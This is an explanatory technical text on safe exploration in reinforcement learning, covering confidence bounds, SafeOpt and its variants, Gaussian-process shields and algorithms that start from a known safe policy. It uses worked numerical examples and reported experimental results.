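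The repair requires the designer to know $\varepsilon$ for actions that nobody has tried. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies regret when the error is bounded only locally instead of across all states and actions. That weaker condition is useful for average reward, but it cannot replace the uniform bound in this repair because a single badly predicted action can cause an accident.

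### Approximately linear values

A weaker assumption requires only that the value of each action, meaning the expected total reward that follows it, is close to linear in the features. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this is not enough for efficient learning.

Their construction is a binary tree with $H$ levels and a reward at only one of its $2^H$ leaves. In a space with many dimensions, every leaf can have a unit feature vector almost perpendicular to all the others. A linear function with the rewarding leaf's vector as its weights equals 1 at that leaf and nearly 0 at the others, so it approximates the reward well. But the learner finds out almost nothing about the other leaves by visiting one, so it may have to try exponentially many.

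The result applies only when the number of features is large compared with $H/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the approximation error. With $H = 50$ levels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the construction requires thousands of features, which is realistic for the last layer of a neural network.

Du and colleagues consider only reward, but replacing the rewarding leaf with a fatal one gives a similar problem for safety. The features still predict the cost of every leaf to within $\varepsilon$, but as in Heaven or Hell, the agent can visit only leaves it already knows to be safe.

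### Learning the features

Some algorithms learn the features from data. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) explores the environment, fits features to the observed transitions and then plans with them. The data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate feature maps, so it can search a very large collection. It assumes that the collection contains the correct map, and it has no safety constraint.

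At least one method, from *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2023), ensures with high probability that every policy it executes while learning the features meets a constraint on expected total cost. It starts from a policy already known to be safe and, like *FLAMBE*, assumes that the correct features are among the candidates.

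A neural network can represent a very large collection of features, but engineers can't check that the collection includes the correct ones or that training will find them. The confidence set in SLUCB-QVI is valid for features fixed in advance by the designer. If a network instead learns its features from the same cost measurements used to build the confidence set, it can fit those measurements perfectly, noise included, and still be wrong about an action that is not in the data. Testing the features on separate data reduces this risk, but only for the kinds of states and actions in those data.

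## Smooth functions and valid uncertainty estimates

Linear structure lets an agent predict the effects of actions far from any it has tried, which is why wrong features can be dangerous. Smoothness is the weaker assumption that similar actions have similar effects. An agent that relies on it can judge an untried action only by similar ones it has tried, so it has to approach unfamiliar actions in small steps.

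The simplest form of the assumption is Lipschitz continuity. Let $f(x)$ be the safety value of an action $x$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

where $d$ measures distance, so $L$ is a limit on the slope. If the agent knows the value at $x_0$, every action within the distance

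$$r = \frac{f(x_0) - h}{L}$$

is safe, because the value cannot fall to the threshold any sooner.

Suppose the safety value is 1 at a known point, the threshold is 0 and the assumed constant is 2. The safe radius is then 0.5. If the true constant is 4, the radius is only 0.25. An agent that assumes 2 may try an action at a distance of 0.4, where the value could be as low as $1 - 4 \times 0.4 = -0.6$.

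With the right constant, an agent can take small steps that get ever closer to the true safety limit without crossing it. In the earlier example where a linear fit let a car exceed its true limit of 0.55, the safety value at extra speed $y$ is $f(y) = 0.3 - y^2$. For $y$ up to 0.8, the slope is never steeper than 1.6. An agent that knows this and can measure $f$ exactly can safely go from 0 to 0.19. After measuring there, it can go to 0.35, then to 0.46, 0.52 and 0.54, measuring at each step.

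However, the agent cannot cross an unsafe region to reach another safe one. If a machine runs safely at low and high speeds but shakes itself apart in between, an agent that starts at low speed never learns that high speeds are safe. In Heaven or Hell, "go" has no neighbours, so smoothness does not help.

### Gaussian processes and the width of the confidence band

Real measurements contain noise, and the agent needs to combine many of them. Most methods in this area use Gaussian-process regression, which gives an estimate of the function at every point together with a standard deviation. It treats the values of $f$ as normally distributed quantities that are correlated with each other. A function $k(x,x')$, the kernel, sets the correlation. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, in which the length scale $\ell$ determines how far a measurement's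 influence reaches. After $t$ measurements, collected in a vector $y_t$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

Here $K_t$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, $k_t(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each measured point, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance the designer assumes.

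A safety proof needs more than a standard deviation. It needs a multiplier $\beta_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\, \sigma_t(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } t$$

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues obtain a version that software can evaluate, using results from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

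$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{\ln \det\!\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} K_t\right) + 2 \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

The second term covers the measurement noise, whose size $R$ the designer has to bound. The first term, $B$, is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of $f$. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the set of functions that one can build from the kernel. If $f$ is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, its norm is

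$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

The norm is large for functions that change abruptly. With a squared exponential kernel and $\ell = 1$, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 2.3. If the same fall happens over a distance of 0.1, the norm is at least 20. A designer who sets $B = 10$ therefore assumes that the function never falls that steeply.

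In most of the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, the norm is 10, the noise is at most 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. For $\delta = 0.01$ and up to 20 measurements, the formula gives a $\beta_t$ between 10.3 and 11.0. Almost all of the band's width therefore comes from $B$, the only quantity the agent does not measure.

The table shows how much this matters after a single measurement of 1 at $x = 0$, with $\ell = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a safety threshold of 0.

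| Distance from the measured point | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound, $\beta = 2$ | Lower bound, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | −3.9 |

With $\beta = 2$, the agent can move on immediately, but with $\beta = 10$, one measurement is not enough to certify even the point where the agent took it. A second measurement of 1 at the same point raises the lower bound there to 0.29.

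### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these bounds to search for the best setting of a machine without trying an unsafe one. A setting might be the gains of a quadrotor's controller or the parameters of a brain-stimulation therapy. Each evaluation is a complete trial, after which the agent receives a noisy measurement of performance. Performance must never fall below $h$. The designer supplies the kernel, $B$, $L$ and a seed set $S_0$ of settings already known to be safe. Each round has five steps.

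1. Compute the interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ for every setting and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds. This gives a lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper bound $u_t(x)$.
2. Extend the safe set. A setting $x'$ joins $S_t$ if some setting $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$.
3. Find the expanders. These are the safe settings that could certify a new one if their true value turned out to be as high as $u_t(x)$.
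4. Find the potential maximisers. These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
5. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, try the setting with the widest interval.

The safety proof uses only the second step. If the confidence band is valid and $L$ is correct, then

$$f(x') \;\ge\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h$$

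so every new member of the safe set is safe. The expanders and maximisers affect only how quickly the agent learns. The algorithm converges to the best setting that it can reach through safe steps, so a better one may remain undiscovered beyond a gap.

### Adding states and dynamics

In SafeOpt, one trial does not affect the next, but an agent in an MDP has to travel through other states to reach the one it wants to examine, and it may be unable to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case. Its example is a rover that must avoid dangerous ground while exploring unknown terrain.

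A state must pass three tests before the rover may visit it. The lower confidence bound must certify it as safe, the rover must be able to reach it through certified states, and from there the rover must be able to return to the states it already knew to be safe. The last test excludes a flat, harmless crater floor if the crater's walls are too steep to climb.

This method adds several assumptions to those of SafeOpt. The number of states is finite, and the transitions between them are deterministic and known. The agent starts in a set of safe states and can move freely among them. Only the safety value of each state is unknown. The method suits a rover when the destination of each command is known but the steepness of the ground there is not. A car that may skid unpredictably violates the assumption of known, deterministic transitions.

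Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) treated the dynamics themselves as unknown in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They use a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers $v$ at every step from every state where $v(x) \le c$, the system stays in that region and eventually settles at the target. A Gaussian process predicts the next state, and the algorithm certifies the largest such region in which even the worst prediction within the confidence band lowers $v$.

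For a system with one state variable, let $v(x) = |x|$. At $x = 0.8$ the model predicts a next state of $0.6 \pm 0.1$, so $v$ falls to at most 0.7 and the state meets the requirement that $v$ decrease. At $x = 1.2$ the prediction is $1.0 \pm 0.3$. The next state could be 1.3, which would increase $v$, so the certified region has to end before 1.2. New data narrow the prediction interval and let the region grow.

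The designer must supply a Lyapunov function, an approximate model of the dynamics, and an initial controller that is stable in some region around the target. The dynamics must be deterministic, and their difference from the approximate model must have a bounded RKHS norm. The algorithm also requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the policy and the Lyapunov function, because it checks only the points of a grid and uses these constants to cover the states in between.

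### Heuristic multipliers and their violation rates

All these proofs depend on a valid $\beta_t$. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of had replaced it with a heuristic. Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2, and other papers used 3 or 4. A constant chosen this way can work well in practice, but the safety theorem no longer applies. Engineers can't tune the constant by trial and error, because each failed trial would be an accident.

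Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band itself. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With $\beta = 2$, the true function left the band in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied widely between functions. The measurements all came from $[0,1]$, while the test covered $[-2,2]$, so it included many places without data, which is where a safety method relies on the band.

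They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 evaluations per run. In the table of results, $B$ is the norm bound in the formula for $\beta_t$, and the true norm was 10. Performance is where the chosen setting's value lies on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the true maximum (100%).

| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
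|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With $B = 2.5$, the average violation rate was below the 1% that $\delta = 0.01$ permits, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and an engineer works with only one function. On the worst function, the rate was 13 times that limit. Overestimating the norm is safe, but when $B$ was twice the true value, more than two thirds of the runs never started exploring.

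The right value of $B$ is therefore important, but Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody currently knows how to derive it from realistic engineering knowledge. The norm has many equivalent expressions, but most need exact values of the function, and numerical methods based on them generally give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound. For some kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This helps intuition, but a car maker can't use it to work out whether the value for a braking controller is 5 or 50.

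The formula also assumes that $f$ belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates. A wrong length scale can violate this assumption, even with the right type of kernel. Many applications adjust the length scale as data arrive, which the proof does not cover.

### Relying on a slope and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues' repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety argument. If the noise never exceeds $E$, a measurement $y$ at $x$ shows that $f(x) \ge y - E$. LoSBO therefore adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set when

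$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty. For example, a measurement of 1 with noise of up to 0.2 and a constant of 2 gives a safe radius of $(1 - 0.2)/2 = 0.4$. Designers still use the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so they can tune $\beta$ freely. A poor value of $\beta$ wastes trials but doesn't endanger the machine.

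In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations and performed better than SafeOpt did with the true norm. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The tests therefore do not show what happens when an engineer underestimates $L$. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and they suspect that it does not in some unusual cases.

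Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are usually unknown too. Estimating the constant from data does not solve the problem, because the agent would have to take the measurements safely before it knew the constant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations and leaves engineers to judge each case.

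Engineers can relate a bound on a function's slope to physical quantities, which is hardly possible with a bound on its RKHS norm. For example, each extra metre per second of speed reduces a car's spare stopping distance by its speed divided by its braking rate. At 20 m/s, that is 2.5 m on the dry road of the earlier examples, 3.3 m on the wet one and 20 m on ice. An engineer can discuss these figures with a tyre manufacturer, but will set the bound too low if they forget about ice.

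### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gaussian process but estimates $B$ instead of guessing it. The norm of the Gaussian-process estimate $\mu_t$ would be too low to serve as $B$, because a function that passes smoothly through a few points can be much simpler than the true one. The algorithm instead generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise but vary elsewhere, and calculates the norm of each. It may discard roughly the 78 largest norms as outliers, and takes the largest of the rest as $B$. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only raise the result, so the guarantee does not depend on it.

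The paper's settings give 99% confidence that $B$ is high enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with $\delta = 0.01$, this guarantees only a $0.9 \times 0.99$, or 89%, probability that a run is safe. A designer can strengthen the guarantee, but reducing the chance that $B$ is too low from one in ten to one in a thousand takes at least about 6,600 random functions.

The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the true function, since nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. They argue that assuming a value for $B$ also restricts which functions are possible, and that their restriction at least adapts to data. Their earlier method, PACSBO, assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions was at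 least as large as the true function's norm.

This answers part of the objection, because the designer no longer has to name a number. But the designer must assume that the real machine's performance resembles a random sum of kernel functions. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, but those functions were also random kernel sums. A machine whose performance collapses just beyond the explored region might not resemble any of the samples. All the data come from settings the agent considered safe, so they contain little evidence about such a collapse.

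The algorithm also did well in more realistic experiments. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies in six simulated environments and then changed the physics, for example by adding wind. The algorithm corrected the policies by adding a constant to each action, which improved the reward in all six environments without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the guess for $B$ was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was large. On a real rotary pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller parameters over 30 trials, all of them safe.

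### A Gaussian-process shield

SafeOpt and its successors choose settings for a whole trial, whereas *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that checks every action. The shield works like the predictive shields that simulate a backup controller, except that it uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics from experience.

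Each prediction, up to $N$ steps ahead, is an ellipsoid that should contain the real state. The agent may act if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a region that the state never leaves under the backup controller. If the check at step $t$ is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, the probability of any violation in an episode is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$.

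The theorem has a long list of assumptions:

- The designer has a linear backup controller and a region that the system never leaves under its control, and the agent starts in that region.
- The disturbances have known bounds, and the variance of the sensor noise is known.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous.
- The Gaussian processes are calibrated, meaning that the real next state lies within a suitable multiple of the predicted uncertainty.
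- The predicted distributions are close enough to normal that the shield can ignore their skewness and heavier tails.

Calibration is again the hardest assumption to check. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Gaussian processes typically satisfy it under the usual regularity conditions, but the shield uses the multiplier for a normal distribution, about 4.3 for $\varepsilon_t = 10^{-5}$, instead of calculating one from a norm bound. It also fits the kernel's parameters to the data. Fiedler and colleagues' objection to fixed multipliers therefore applies here too.

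In all ten test environments, the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation at the end of training. The table compares its average return over five runs with that of the dynamic predictive shield by Banerjee and colleagues and that of CPO, which constrains only the expected cost. The predictive shield used the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic predictive shield | CPO | CPO: probability of staying safe |
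|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 0.980 |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 0.995 |
| Reach a target past obstacles, hardest version | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 0.924 |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.976 |

In seven of the ten tasks, the new shield had the highest return among the perfectly safe methods or tied for it. Some of these differences, including the one on the obstacle task, are small compared with the variation between runs. On the pole-balancing task, staying safe meant a return about four fifths lower than CPO's.

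The perfect scores are from the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes were calibrated. The guarantee holds only once the model is good enough, so the first data must be collected safely some other way, such as by running the backup controller inside its own region.

### More dimensions

SafeOpt calculates its bounds on a grid. With 100 values for each setting, three settings give a million points and six give $10^{12}$. Fiedler and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond three dimensions. LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls around the measured points, so their variant, LoS-GP-UCB, can search each ball with ordinary gradient methods instead of a grid. They ran it on test functions with up to ten dimensions. Tokmak and colleagues instead draw small cubes around each measured point and put a separate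 grid in each, which worked for up to eight action variables. They also estimate a separate norm for each cube, so their assumption about random functions has to hold in every cube.

Both remedies make it easier to choose the next trial, but the agent still needs more trials. With a safe radius of 0.25, one measurement can certify up to 20% of a unit square but only about two millionths of a ten-dimensional unit cube. Certifying the whole cube would take more than 400,000 measurements. An agent that only wants a better setting near its starting point can find one with far fewer.

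Gaussian processes also become slow with large amounts of data. Exact calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take a thousand times as long. Goodall and Belardinelli approximate the calculation using a small set of representative points, while methods such as ActSafe use an ensemble of neural networks in larger problems.

The hopping robot in the table has 11 state variables and 3 actions, more than most systems in this literature. Goodall and Belardinelli designed its backup controller by linearising the simulator's own equations, which a designer facing unknown dynamics could not do. With $\varepsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees only a 90% probability of a safe episode. The robot never fell and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the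 learned policy never controlled it.

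## A safe policy known in advance

An agent that learns from its own experience must act in its first episode, before it has any data. If the constraint must hold in that episode too, somebody must give the agent at least one safe way to act. Almost every proof of safety during learning therefore assumes that something is already known to be safe. SLUCB-QVI assumes a known safe action in each state, SafeOpt assumes a seed set of safe settings, and OPSE-LCMDP, the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, assumes a safe policy. Methods that start with a model of the transitions can compute a safe action instead.

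| Known in advance | Where it has to be safe | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| A safe action in each state | In every state the agent can reach | Every step |
| A seed set | At one or more settings, or in one or more states | Every trial, or every state the agent visits |
| A safe policy with margin $\xi$ | On average, from the starting state | The expected total of every episode |

The most demanding of the three assumptions is that every state has a safe action. It also provides a safe policy, which is to take that action in every state. If the safe action has a cost of 0.2 per step and the limit is 0.5 per step, this policy accumulates a cost of 20 over 100 steps, against a budget of 50. A safe policy can also exist when some states have no safe action. For example, a careful driving policy can average 99 steps in lane out of 100, even though no action is safe once the car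 is sliding towards the ditch.

A seed set can be as small as one setting, but the agent can only expand it if it also knows how quickly safety can change nearby. Starting from a safe policy doesn't require this knowledge. The designer only has to know how safe the policy is on average, but the resulting guarantee also covers only average safety.

All three need some slack. A seed exactly at the safety threshold has a safe radius of zero, so SafeOpt cannot leave it. A policy that only just meets the constraint leaves no room to try anything riskier.

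### A safe policy that exists but that nobody knows

The Slater condition requires that some policy stays strictly within the constraint threshold, but not that the learner knows which one. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) lists the existence of such a policy and the learner's knowledge of it as separate assumptions.

The original Heaven or Hell problem shows why it is not enough for a safe policy to exist. One of two actions is harmful, and the agent cannot tell which. Always playing the harmless action would be safe, but whatever probabilities the agent gives the two actions, it may be giving the harmful one a probability of 1/2 or more.

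Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give two algorithms that assume different knowledge of a strictly safe policy. If the agent has such a policy and knows its expected cost, the first algorithm lets it learn with a high probability of zero violation. If the agent knows that such a policy exists and knows its expected cost, but does not have the policy itself, the second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes.

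With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, that constant is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ units of cost, even without hidden constants and logarithms, while one episode can exceed its cap by at most 10 units. The measure also lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

Kitamura and colleagues explain their method first for a bandit, which is a problem with only one step per episode. In round $k$, the agent has an estimate $\hat u_k(\pi)$ of each policy's utility and a width $w_k(\pi)$, such that the true utility lies within $w_k(\pi)$ of the estimate with high probability. It has a similar estimate $\hat r_k(\pi)$ for reward. It then looks for the policy that solves

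$$\max_{\pi} \; \hat r_k(\pi) + \text{bonus}_k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat u_k(\pi) - w_k(\pi) \ge b$$

As in SLUCB-QVI, the agent overestimates the reward of unfamiliar policies and underestimates their safety, so any policy that passes the safety test under these estimates is safe if the confidence bounds hold.

At first, this problem may have no solution. Suppose the car must average 95 steps in lane, and its careful policy averages 99, so $\xi = 4$. After a few episodes, the estimate for the careful policy might be 99 with a width of 6. Its pessimistic utility is then 93, which is below the required 95. The estimates for all other policies are less certain, so those policies may fail too.

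Algorithms that are given a safe action avoid this by treating its cost as known when they calculate the confidence bounds. This works because an action is a single feature vector. A policy in an MDP chooses different actions in different states and can be a complicated nonlinear function, so Kitamura and colleagues needed a different method.

### When to play the safe policy

Their rule is to play the safe policy $\pi_{\text{sf}}$ whenever

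$$w_k(\pi_{\text{sf}}) > \frac{\xi}{2}$$

and otherwise to solve the problem above. The car therefore plays its careful policy until the width for that policy has fallen to 2 steps. The agent knows that the policy is safe from the start, but it needs data on it before the pessimistic problem has a solution. Liu and colleagues had used a similar rule, in which the agent plays the safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the cap.

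Once the width is small enough, a mixture of the safe policy and the best policy $\pi^*$ passes the test. Let the agent play $\pi^*$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_{\text{sf}}$ otherwise. The estimate can be too low by one width, and the test subtracts another, so the proof allows for two. The safe policy clears the threshold by at least $\xi$ and the best policy at least meets it, so the mixture passes if

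$$(1-\alpha)\big(\xi - 2w_k(\pi_{\text{sf}})\big) - 2\alpha\, w_k(\pi^*) \;\ge\; 0$$

which means

$$\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\xi - 2w_k(\pi_{\text{sf}})}{\xi - 2w_k(\pi_{\text{sf}}) + 2w_k(\pi^*)}$$

If the car's widths are 1 for the careful policy and 10 for the best one, $\alpha$ can be up to $2/22$, or about 9%. Once the best policy's width has also fallen to 1, $\alpha$ can be up to 50%.

The agent can't compute this mixture, because it doesn't know $\pi^*$. The mixture is used only to show that the problem has a solution and that the agent's choice looks at least as good as the mixture. Because the mixture earns less than $\pi^*$, the reward bonus has to be larger, as in SLUCB-QVI. Here it grows by a factor proportional to $1/\xi$.

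### How often the agent needs it

Playing the safe policy provides data about it, so its width shrinks. With $d$ features, the sum of the squared widths of all the policies the agent plays over $K$ rounds is at most $8dC_u^2\ln(2K/\delta)$, where $C_u$ is the multiplier in the confidence bound. Each deployment of the safe policy adds more than $\xi^2/4$ to this sum. Dividing one by the other gives

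$$\text{deployments} \;\le\; \frac{32\,d\,C_u^2}{\xi^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

The table applies this to 100 million rounds with two features and $\delta = 0.05$. The noise and the size of the unknown parameters are both set to 1, so expected utilities lie between −1 and 1.

| Margin $\xi$ | Most deployments | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 530,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 million | 2.1% |
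| 0.1 | 8.5 million | 8.5% |
| 0.05 | 34 million | 34% |

Halving the margin quadruples the bound. When the margin is below about 0.03, the bound exceeds the total number of rounds, so it is uninformative. Ten times as many rounds raise the bound by only 20%.

### OPSE-LCMDP

In a linear MDP with long episodes, the same planning problem is hard to solve. Linear programming works for small problems, but the computation it needs grows with the number of states. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs, which also allowed violations, needed about $K^H$ operations, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps.

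OPSE-LCMDP (Optimistic-Pessimistic Softmax Exploration for Linear CMDP) instead searches over a single number, the weight $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$, it computes a policy that favours actions for which optimistic reward plus $\lambda$ times pessimistic utility is high. It then takes the following steps in each episode.

1. Try the largest permitted $\lambda$, which puts the most weight on safety. If even that policy fails the pessimistic test, play the safe policy.
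2. Otherwise try $\lambda = 0$. If that policy passes, play it.
3. Otherwise halve the range of $\lambda$ repeatedly to find a small value whose policy passes, and play that policy.

Every policy the agent plays has either passed the pessimistic test or is the safe policy itself, so there are no violations if the assumptions hold. The first step replaces the explicit rule about widths. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it stops choosing the safe policy once the agent is confident enough about it, after a number of deployments of order $d^3H^4\xi^{-2}\log K$. With high probability, the regret is at most

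$$\tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{d^3K}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4\sqrt{d^5K}}{\xi}\right)$$

The first term is the regret of a standard algorithm without a constraint. The second comes from playing the safe policy, and the third from being pessimistic about all other policies.

These bounds are too loose to plan with. For the car, with 100 steps per episode, three features and a margin of 4, the bound on deployments is about 170 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ten seconds per episode, that is more than 50 years of careful driving. The third term is 7,500 times the first. In simulations on several linear CMDPs, the algorithm never violated the constraint and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while the earlier algorithm violated the constraint.

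The theory also covers only one constraint and a fixed starting state. With several constraints, $\lambda$ becomes a list of numbers, and repeated halving no longer works.

### The cost of a small margin

Some of the dependence on $\xi$ is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues of order $\max\{\sqrt{AK},\, \xi^{-2}\}$ for bandits with $A$ actions, so the $\xi^{-2}$ term must stay. The factor $1/\xi$ in front of $\sqrt{K}$ appears in the bound for every existing algorithm they list, but not in the lower bound. Whether an algorithm could avoid it was an open question in 2025.

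Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, shed light on this by separating the margin of the given policy, $\xi$, from the best margin any policy has, the Slater constant $\zeta$. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, has regret of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{\xi\zeta}$$

and they prove that no algorithm with zero violation can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms. With a million episodes, $\xi = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, this comes to 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a method whose regret is $\sqrt{K}/\xi$.

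The first term of the lower bound comes from an attractive action whose cost is either exactly at the cap or above it by $1/(8\sqrt{K})$. The agent cannot reliably tell these cases apart in $K$ rounds, so it has to play other actions often enough to be safe in both. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and a million rounds, it must play them at least 0.12% of the time. If each of those rounds loses half a unit of reward, the total loss is about 620 units.

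The second term comes from two attractive actions, one with the best margin and one that is unsafe. Until the agent knows which is which, it can try them only rarely, and a smaller $\xi$ makes these trials rarer.

Zuo and Stradi designed their algorithm for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes, but the rewards in these lower-bound examples are constant, so the result seems to apply to ordinary CMDPs too. If so, an agent whose safe policy has the best margin cannot avoid the factor $1/\xi$, while an agent with a barely safe policy can replace it with the smaller factor $1/\zeta$.

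MA-OPS does this by using the given policy to find a better one. It picks the policy that looks as if it could have the largest margin and calculates an upper bound $c_{\max}$ on that policy's expected cost. If this exceeds the cap $b$, the agent plays the given policy, whose cost is at most $c_0$, with probability

$$\frac{c_{\max} - b}{c_{\max} - c_0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. The search ends when the agent has a policy with at least half the best margin.

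For example, suppose the car's cap is 5 steps out of lane and the candidate's upper bound is 25. If the given policy averages 1 step, the car can try the candidate in one episode in six. If the given policy averages 4.9, it can do so in only one in 201. Under the theorem, neither case is a violation, because the expected cost is within the cap, but the car still drives some whole episodes with a policy that may average 25 steps out of lane.

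### When the claimed margin is wrong

The designer might believe the careful policy averages 1 step out of lane when it really averages 4.9, just inside the cap of 5. The effect of this mistake depends on the algorithm.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm plays the careful policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below 3, the midpoint between 1 and 5. A valid pessimistic estimate never falls below the true value of 4.9, so the car plays the careful policy forever, staying safe but never improving. Kitamura and colleagues' bandit algorithm stops playing the safe policy once the width is small, whatever the estimate is, and its planning problem may then have no solution.

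The mixing rule is less forgiving because it uses the claimed cost directly. It plays the candidate in one episode out of six. If the candidate really averages 25 steps out of lane, the expected total is

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 4.9 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 25 = 8.25$$

which is well over the cap, even though the careful policy is safe.

If the policy assumed to be safe is actually unsafe, every episode in which the agent plays it is a violation. OPSE-LCMDP returns to that policy whenever no other policy passes the pessimistic test, so the violations can continue for a long time. Policies that pass the test are still safe, because it relies on the data rather than on the designer's claim.

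### Where a safe policy comes from

The most natural source of a safe policy is a controller that already runs the machine. Its records make this assumption easier to check than most. If a driving controller's true average is 96 steps in lane per episode, with a standard deviation of 10, about 270 recorded episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the average is above 95. But the records apply only to the conditions they were made in, so a controller with a margin of 4 on dry roads may have none on ice.

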